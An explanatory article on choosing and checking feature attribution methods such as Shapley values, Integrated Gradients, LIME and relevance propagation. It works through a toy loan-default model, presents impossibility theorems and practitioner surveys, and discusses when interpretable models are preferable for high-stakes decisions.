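# Choosing and checking feature attribution methods for high-stakes and scientific use

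## What feature attributions are and how they are computed

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that divides the credit for a single output among those inputs. Suppose a model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 80%, while the average over past applicants is 43%. An attribution might assign 21 of the 37 extra percentage points to a missed payment and the other 16 to high debt.

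People compute feature attributions partly because a model can be accurate for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. When they computed attributions for one post, the credit went to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

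Researchers have since proposed dozens of methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main families and concludes that all of them make assumptions. Each assumes something about what it means for a feature to be absent, and its numbers mean little to a reader who does not know that assumption.

### The parts of an attribution

The model is a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns one real number. Many models return more than one number. An image classifier, for example, returns a score for each class, so the user has to choose one class and hold it fixed. The user also has to choose between raw scores (logits) and the probabilities that classifiers usually compute from them, which sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointing out that a class's probability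 can also rise because the scores of other classes fall.

The features are whatever receives the attribution scores, and they need not be the model's raw inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used whole words for text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels for images, since few people can make sense of a weight on one colour channel of one pixel. Using such features limits what an attribution can explain. For example, a list of present and absent patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

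A toy model makes the remaining parts concrete. Let the estimated risk of default be

f = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.2D + 0.2MD

where M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds a further 0.2 when both problems occur together. The model therefore returns 0.1 for an applicant with neither problem, 0.4 for a missed payment alone, 0.3 for high debt alone and 0.8 for both. In the background data, a sample of past applicants, 40% have both problems, 40% have neither, and each of the two mixed cases makes up 10%. The mean output is

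0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.43.

The applicant in question has M = D = 1 and a score of 0.8.

An attribution explains a difference, so it needs a reference to compare the input with. The reference can be a single baseline input, such as an applicant with neither problem, or a sample of background data. With the background sample as the reference, the difference to explain is 0.8 − 0.43 = 0.37. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how people ordinarily blame a cause, with an idea in mind of what would have happened without it.

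Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so many methods also need a value function, written v(S). It is a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set S count as known. Two rules dominate:

- The interventional value function keeps the known features as they are and fills in the others from the background data, regardless of what the known ones are.
- The conditional value function fills in the others only with values that are likely given the known ones. In the toy example, someone with a missed payment would mostly get high debt as well.

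Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the SHAP family of methods and its software in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined SHAP with the conditional rule but approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional rule. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this approximation was itself the right definition. The two rules agree when features are independent and generally differ when they are correlated, as M and D are here.

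All of this concerns local explanation, which explains one output for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Neither can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

### Shapley values, worked through

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the features are the players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far v moves when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that movement over every possible order:

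φᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of the features.

The toy model needs only four values of v. With the interventional rule they are as follows.

- Nothing known: v = 0.43, the mean output.
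- Only M = 1 known: half of the background applicants have high debt, so v = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.
- Only D = 1 known: half have missed a payment, so v = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.
- Both known: v = 0.80.

With two features there are two orders.

| Order | Movement when M arrives | Movement when D arrives |
|---|---|---|
| M, then D | 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.17 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| D, then M | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12 |
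| Average | **0.21** | **0.16** |

The attributions sum to 0.37, exactly the difference to be explained. This property is called completeness. Adding M first raises the output by 0.17, while adding it second raises the output by 0.25, because a missed payment raises the score more for someone known to have high debt. Neither figure is more correct, and averaging them is a convention for dividing the two features' joint effect between them.

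For an applicant with neither problem, the same steps give −0.19 for M and −0.14 for D, which together lower the score from 0.43 to 0.1. So a feature whose value is zero can still have a large attribution, because not having missed a payment is informative.

Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation. Two features have four subsets, but twenty have more than a million, and each subset may need many runs of the model. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of orders or subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear regression to sampled subsets. Some models, such as decision trees, allow faster exact calculation.

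### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is much cheaper. It needs a single backward pass through a neural network and uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input x.

Simonyan and colleagues took the size of this slope at each pixel and drew the results as an image called a saliency map. If M and D could vary continuously, the slopes at the applicant's position would be 0.3 + 0.2D = 0.5 for M and 0.2 + 0.2M = 0.4 for D. These slopes are rates of change, so they need not add up to any particular difference in output.

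Slopes can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole change in output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

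IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 over a distance of 2, so x gets its full credit of 1. A computer typically evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line to approximate the integral.

With a baseline of M = D = 0, the loan applicant's slope for M at position α is 0.3 + 0.2α, which averages 0.4. The slope for D averages 0.3. These attributions sum to 0.7, the difference between the model's output at the baseline (0.1) and its output for the applicant (0.8). They differ from the Shapley values above only because the reference is different. Using each background applicant in turn as the baseline and averaging the results gives the Shapley values again, 0.21 and 0.16.

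The two methods agree here because the model is very simple. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they disagree, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to be explained. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point along the line after the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

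### Occlusion, LIME and relevance propagation

Occlusion covers part of the input and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs while watching the classifier's output. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball". In the loan example, setting M to 0 lowers the score by 0.5 and setting D to 0 lowers it by 0.4. These drops total 0.9, more than the 0.7 drop from removing both problems, because occlusion counts their joint effect twice.

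LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near the input with a simpler one. It makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results and uses the coefficients as the attributions. In the loan example, if switching a feature off sets it to 0 and all four combinations get equal weight, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 and an intercept of 0.05. It predicts 0.75 for the applicant, while the real model returns 0.8, because a linear model cannot reproduce the joint effect. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

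Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of relevance. Their basic rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same in every layer down to the input. They define the method by constraints such as this conservation of the total, and many different rules satisfy them. One rule that conserves the total gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues reject that as unrealistic for many problems, so conserving the total is not enough to make an attribution sensible.

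### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does when its inputs change, while plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to a person. The model responds more strongly to missed payments (M) than to debt (D), so attributions of 0.21 for M and 0.16 for D rank the two correctly. A loan officer who believes that debt matters more may still find these values implausible, but the officer's disagreement is with the model rather than the attribution.

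Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, but the highlights would not show how the model decides. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

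Experiments support this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies models trained partly on objectives for their explanations, in settings with a known shortcut, a cue that helps the model get the answer for the wrong reason. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

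Faithfulness is hard to capture with one measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Stability is how little an attribution changes across reruns, retrained models or small changes to the input. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures it by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input for nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the rank correlation between two independent evaluations, and proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties at once. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that returned the same list for every applicant would be perfectly stable but worthless.

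### How people choose and check methods now

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had direct experience with methods for explaining existing models, and asked each about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, used by 70.6%, and respondents named 16 feature attribution techniques. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing their method; 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research.

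Respondents were even less consistent in checking their explanations. In total, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. These were the 14.7% who expected their explanations to be correct because they matched expectations, and the 8.8% who had not checked and were not sure. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because experts know the subject but not what the model has learned about it. Only 35.3% used a quantitative metric.

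The sample is small, 70.6% of respondents worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more eager to respond, so the figures are a poor guide to what banks or hospitals do. They do suggest that experience with the methods is not enough to choose and check them well, since 44.1% of respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation and 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose.

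## Stating the question, and when an attribution cannot answer it

Choosing a method is difficult partly because people use attributions for different purposes. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to build trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Research papers offer little guidance. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 conference papers on explainability, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

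People usually bring one of four questions to an attribution:

- Which features moved this output away from the reference?
- What would change the output?
- Does the model use a feature it should ignore, such as an applicant's race or a watermark on an X-ray?
- What is true of the world? For example, does high debt cause people to default?

An attribution answers only the question about the reference. In the loan example, the Shapley values of 0.21 for the missed payment (M) and 0.16 for high debt (D) do not show what the score would be without the high debt. No calculation on the model alone can show whether debt causes default, because the model may have learned only a correlation.

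Readers often infer more from an attribution than it supports. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which researchers wanted to know which eligibility criteria they could drop from clinical trials. The researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unsafe in general.

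### An attribution and a slope with opposite signs

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

and explain the output at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at the input. A complete method has to give the only feature the whole difference, so the attribution is −0.25. The slope is 1.5x − 1, which at x = 1 is +0.5. Raising x to 1.1 therefore raises the output, from −0.25 to about −0.19.

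Both numbers are correct. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to about −0.33 and then rises to −0.25. The attribution measures the net change over that range, while the slope gives the direction of change at x = 1. Someone who lowered x slightly because its attribution was negative would lower the output too, to about −0.29 at x = 0.9.

The model −0.25x has the same outputs at 0 and 1, so its attribution is also −0.25, but its output falls as x rises. The attribution alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models. An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. The model x² − x has an attribution of 0 at the same point, but its slope there is 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives multi-feature examples in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0.

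How often the signs differ depends on the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference has a mean of 0 and its average value of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models. The published proposition omits the zero-mean condition, but the proof depends on it. A single baseline of 0 does not meet the condition on xⁿ. With n = 2, it gives opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 1, which happens about 15% of the time.

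### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user picks an input, one feature and a neighbourhood around that feature's current value. The test is between two descriptions of the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". The user sees the attribution and chooses a description by any rule, including a random one.

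Specificity is the probability of choosing "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing "falls" when it does fall. Both are worst-case figures, so each refers to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both qualify.
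- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that fit either description inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.
- The reference has some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. With a background sample, one such example is enough.

Under these assumptions, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

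A coin toss classifies falling and rising cases correctly with probability 0.5 each. A rule that catches at least 90% of falling cases on every model cannot guarantee catching more than 10% of rising ones. So no method of interpreting the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof builds two models that the user cannot tell apart. It starts with a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. By completeness and linearity, a feature's attribution is its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the reference. The proof then makes the function rise inside the neighbourhood of the input and tilts it up or down outside. The tilt changes the average over the reference without changing the function near the input, so the attribution can take any value, including 0.

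A function that falls inside the neighbourhood can be constructed in the same way, also with an attribution of 0, so the user sees 0 in both cases. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability p when the attribution is 0, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

This argument does not apply to plain gradients because they do not depend on what the model does far from the input. They give the right direction for a small enough step, though they can mislead about a larger one. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP either. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but say it would need a different proof.

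### The experiments

Because a theorem about all possible networks might not matter for the ones people train, Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and sampled 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on the altered copies.

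One task was recourse, which means finding what a person could change to get a different decision. It tested whether the attribution could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering the feature would. The other task was spotting spurious features. It tested whether the size of the attribution could predict if the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, varying more than it did in 80% of comparison cases.

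SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods (plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero.

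Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the simpler methods did better because both tasks concern behaviour near the input. They report similar results for changes from 1% to 50% of a feature's range, so the finding does not depend on the 10% figure. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

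The theorem shows that misleading models exist in any rich class, but it doesn't show that a particular bank has one. If the bank's model is linear, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the reference, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the weight. How much a user can learn from an attribution therefore depends heavily on what they already know about the model.

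Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe the user's prior knowledge as a class of functions that the model might be. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction had left possible. SHAP values for a decision tree of unlimited depth are uninformative by this definition. For almost any finite set of other inputs, and any choice of predictions on them, some tree makes those predictions and has the same SHAP values. If the user knows that the tree has limited depth, SHAP values become informative.

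Gradients follow the same pattern. A gradient is informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope changes. A limit on steepness alone is not enough, because the slope could still change direction just beyond the input. Collecting explanations for any number of additional inputs does not make an uninformative method informative.

Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is a minimal requirement, and an explanation can meet it and still be of little use. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be good leads in debugging, where someone can follow them up. The credit given to "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier described earlier was such a lead, and deleting the word and rerunning the classifier would test it. Someone who receives an explanation of a loan decision usually can't follow it up this way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms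 to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving recipients extra information about an explanation's robustness and validity, with instructions for reading it.

### Querying the model directly

The simplest way to find out how a change affects the output is to make the change and run the model. As in the earlier occlusion example, setting M to 0 lowers the loan applicant's output from 0.8 to 0.3, and setting D to 0 lowers it to 0.4. If the lender approves applicants with an estimated risk below 0.35, removing the missed payment would reverse the decision, but removing the debt would not. This can't be worked out from the attributions of 0.21 and 0.16.

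Two yes-or-no features allow only four inputs, so four runs describe this model completely. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, testing whether changes of up to 5% can move the output by 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, roughly 20,000 runs on random inputs give about a 90% chance of detecting such a response, with no false alarms. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature. Both figures assume that the responsive region is not at the edge of the tested range, where random inputs would hit it less often.

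Queries can also test whether a model uses a forbidden feature. The tester changes only that feature and repeats this for many inputs. If the output ever changes, the model uses the feature. If it never does, that is evidence, but not proof, that the model ignores the feature.

People easily confuse a model's direct use of a feature with a correlation between that feature and the model's output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS did not. A tool that ignores race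 can still give racial groups very different scores, and detecting this requires comparing the groups' scores.

### Counterfactuals and partial dependence

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision, ideally the closest one. Rudin's example is an applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Günther and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because every input nearer to the original must get the original decision. But practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. For a complex model, inputs right next to the counterfactual it finds may get the original decision, so it is worth querying those too.

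A counterfactual helps the applicant only if the change is possible. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and clearing the debt leaves the example applicant at 0.4, still above the lender's limit. Attributions do not take this constraint into account. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) studied a logistic regression model on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. In that study, 41.0% of rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, but only 22.7% of SHAP explanations included any feature that would have worked. A version of SHAP that took account of possible actions reached only 29.7%. Logistic regression is a simple model, so this failure has little to do with complexity. It occurs because SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the prediction, rather than whether changing that feature could reverse the decision.

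Partial dependence suits questions about the model's average behaviour. It sets one feature to a chosen value for everyone in the dataset, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. In the loan example, the average output is 0.2 with M = 0 and 0.6 with M = 1, a difference of 0.4. This difference does not show that the effect of a missed payment depends on debt. A missed payment adds 0.3 for people without high debt and 0.5 for people with it.

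### When to use an interpretable model instead

Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by using a model that people can follow from input to output. Her best-known example is a list of three rules found by an algorithm called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if people enter 1% of those factors incorrectly, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

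The comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin says, it might be interpretable if its owner published it.

Her broader claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly on tables with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved performance much more than the choice of algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many models are often about equally good, so there may be an interpretable one among them.

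Recent comparisons partly support her. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) add up a learned curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had a mean AUC of 0.9080 on 24 real-world datasets, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM, a popular black-box method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) EBMs also beat XGBoost, another black-box method, on the regression datasets in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026). But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found no stable ranking of them for classification, so no single one is a safe default for that task.

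Boosted trees such as LightGBM and XGBoost are also no longer the best-performing models on tabular data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, consists entirely of highly optimised automated systems and foundation models, which are networks pretrained for use on many different tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that the foundation model Kumo-Tabular won 94.6% of its comparisons with other methods on the same benchmark. An EBM that matches boosted trees may therefore still fall short of the best black box. Win rates do not show by how much, so an organisation has to compare both kinds of model on its own data. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable alternatives were. Her stronger proposal would ban the black box if an interpretable model performed equally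 well.

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and could replace it. Her argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. But a query result such as "setting M to 0 gives 0.3" is exactly true, and so is a correctly computed Shapley value if readers take it only as a share of the difference from the reference. Rudin suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions".

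Philosophers have replied that approximations can be useful even when they are false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which ignores interactions between particles because they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. But this standard allows a simplification to distort only what makes no difference, and Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail to meet it.

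Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, rely more on user studies. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had saliency maps. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made joint decisions worse. Developers therefore have to show that explanations help in each use.

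For some tasks, an interpretable model is not an option. Moshkovitz and colleagues note, for example, that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. For high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, it makes sense to fit an interpretable model first and use a black box only if it is meaningfully more accurate.

| Question | Tool | Result or caution |
|---|---|---|
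| Which features moved this output away from the reference? | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | M: 0.21, D: 0.16, relative to past applicants |
| Which way does the output move after a very small change? | Gradient | Can mislead about larger changes |
| What would a particular change do to the output? | Run the model on the changed input | M = 0 gives 0.3; D = 0 gives 0.4 |
| What would reverse the decision? | Counterfactual search, limited to possible changes | Query nearby inputs as well |
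| Does the model use a forbidden or spurious feature directly? | Vary that feature alone across many inputs | Unchanged outputs are not proof |
| Do scores differ between groups? | Compare the groups' scores | Can happen without direct use of group membership |
| How does the output vary with a feature on average? | Partial dependence | 0.2 without a missed payment, 0.6 with one |
| How does the model reach all of its outputs? | Interpretable model | Compare its accuracy with a black box on the same data |
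| What is true of the world? | Evidence from outside the model | An attribution can only suggest what to study |

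## What the theoretical guarantees do and do not promise

When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie in the method, the model or the artificial inputs used in the test. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated these causes. They therefore started with axioms, properties that any sensible method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. Shapley had taken the same approach in game theory.

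### The axioms

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the difference in output, Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′). With background data, the mean output replaces f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ ≠ 0.
- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. For Shapley values, φᵢ = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. For Integrated Gradients, φᵢ = 0 if f does not depend on xᵢ.
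- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal credit. For Shapley values, φᵢ = φⱼ if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither. For Integrated Gradients, φᵢ = φⱼ if swapping the features never changes f and they have equal values in both x and x′.
- Linearity: φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g) for any models f and g and any numbers a and b.
- Consistency: if a model changes from v to v′ so that v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ does not fall.
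- Implementation invariance: if two models return the same output for every input, they get the same attributions.

The two versions of symmetry explain why Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagreed in the earlier example, where the output was the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. The output is 0 when only one input is present, whichever one it is, so the Shapley version requires an equal split. The Integrated Gradients version does not apply because the two inputs have different values.

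### Uniqueness of Shapley values

Shapley proved that only one method satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom for every possible value function. In 1985 Peyton Young proved that consistency can replace both linearity and the null player axiom, and Lundberg and Lee based their case for SHAP on his result.

The loan example shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. Knowing only about the missed payment (M) adds 0.17 to the mean output of 0.43, and knowing only about the high debt (D) adds 0.12. Knowing both raises the output to 0.80, which is 0.08 more than these separate effects explain. Completeness and the null player axiom assign the 0.17 to M and the 0.12 to D. Symmetry and completeness split the 0.08 equally between them. Linearity means the parts can be added, giving 0.21 for M and 0.16 for D.

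This argument depends on v, but the theorem does not determine which v to use. With the conditional value function, v is 0.72 when only M is known and 0.70 when only D is known. The attributions become 0.195 for M and 0.175 for D, which also satisfy the axioms.

The choice of v also determines which features the null player axiom guarantees zero credit. Suppose a model returns M and ignores D. The interventional rule gives D no credit, but the conditional rule gives it 0.15, because people with high debt have usually also missed a payment. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) warns that Shapley values can lose the null player property in this way when v depends on the data distribution as well as the model.

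### Uniqueness of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths also satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the null player axiom. With a baseline of M = D = 0, the straight line attributes 0.4 to M and 0.3 to D. A path that changes M first attributes 0.3 to M and 0.4 to D, and one that changes D first attributes 0.5 to M and 0.2 to D.

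Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path in two steps. They first claim that only path methods satisfy those four axioms, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing project costs. In a path method, each feature moves steadily from its baseline value to its final value. They then argue that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the first claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, and once attributions can be negative, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

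In the loan model, such a path can give a nonsensical attribution. Suppose the path starts at M = D = 0 and makes a loop by raising M to 1, raising D to 1, lowering M to 0 and lowering D to 0. Each loop moves 0.2 of credit from M to D. If the path makes three loops and then follows the straight line, M gets −0.2 and D gets 0.9. These sum to the required 0.7, but the negative credit for M makes no sense because a missed payment always raises the score in this model.

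Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. For models whose slopes change continuously, a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the null player axiom if and only if it is a weighted average of steady paths. With a further condition, the result also holds for many networks whose slopes change abruptly.

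Even the repaired theorem does not single out Integrated Gradients. Shapley values with a single baseline are also an average of steady paths, each of which changes one feature at a time, and they satisfy symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), cited by Lundstrom and colleagues, pointed out that other single-path methods also satisfy all the original axioms. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values at both ends, so a method can use the straight line in those cases, as Integrated Gradients does, and another steady path elsewhere.

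*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify Integrated Gradients. Anyone who calls it "the unique method" therefore needs to say which axioms and which class of methods they mean.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance sounds undemanding, but some popular methods fail it. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, a common building block of neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

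A = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

B = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

If x₁ is at least 1, the two expressions are equal. If x₁ is below 1, both networks return 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1.

One form of layer-wise relevance propagation divides relevance in proportion to contributions and gives no share to constants. In network A, the inner units contribute 3 and −1, which total 2. Dividing the output of 1 in these proportions gives x₁ 1.5 and x₂ −0.5. In network B, the inner units contribute 2 and −1, which total 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. The attributions differ only because the networks subtract the 1 at different points.

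DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input, gives the same two conflicting attributions when the reference is zero. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Assigning constants a share of the relevance removes the conflict, since x₁ then gets 3 and x₂ gets −1 in both networks. But these attributions sum to 2 instead of 1, because the constant gets the remaining −1. In this example, relevance propagation can satisfy completeness or invariance but not both.

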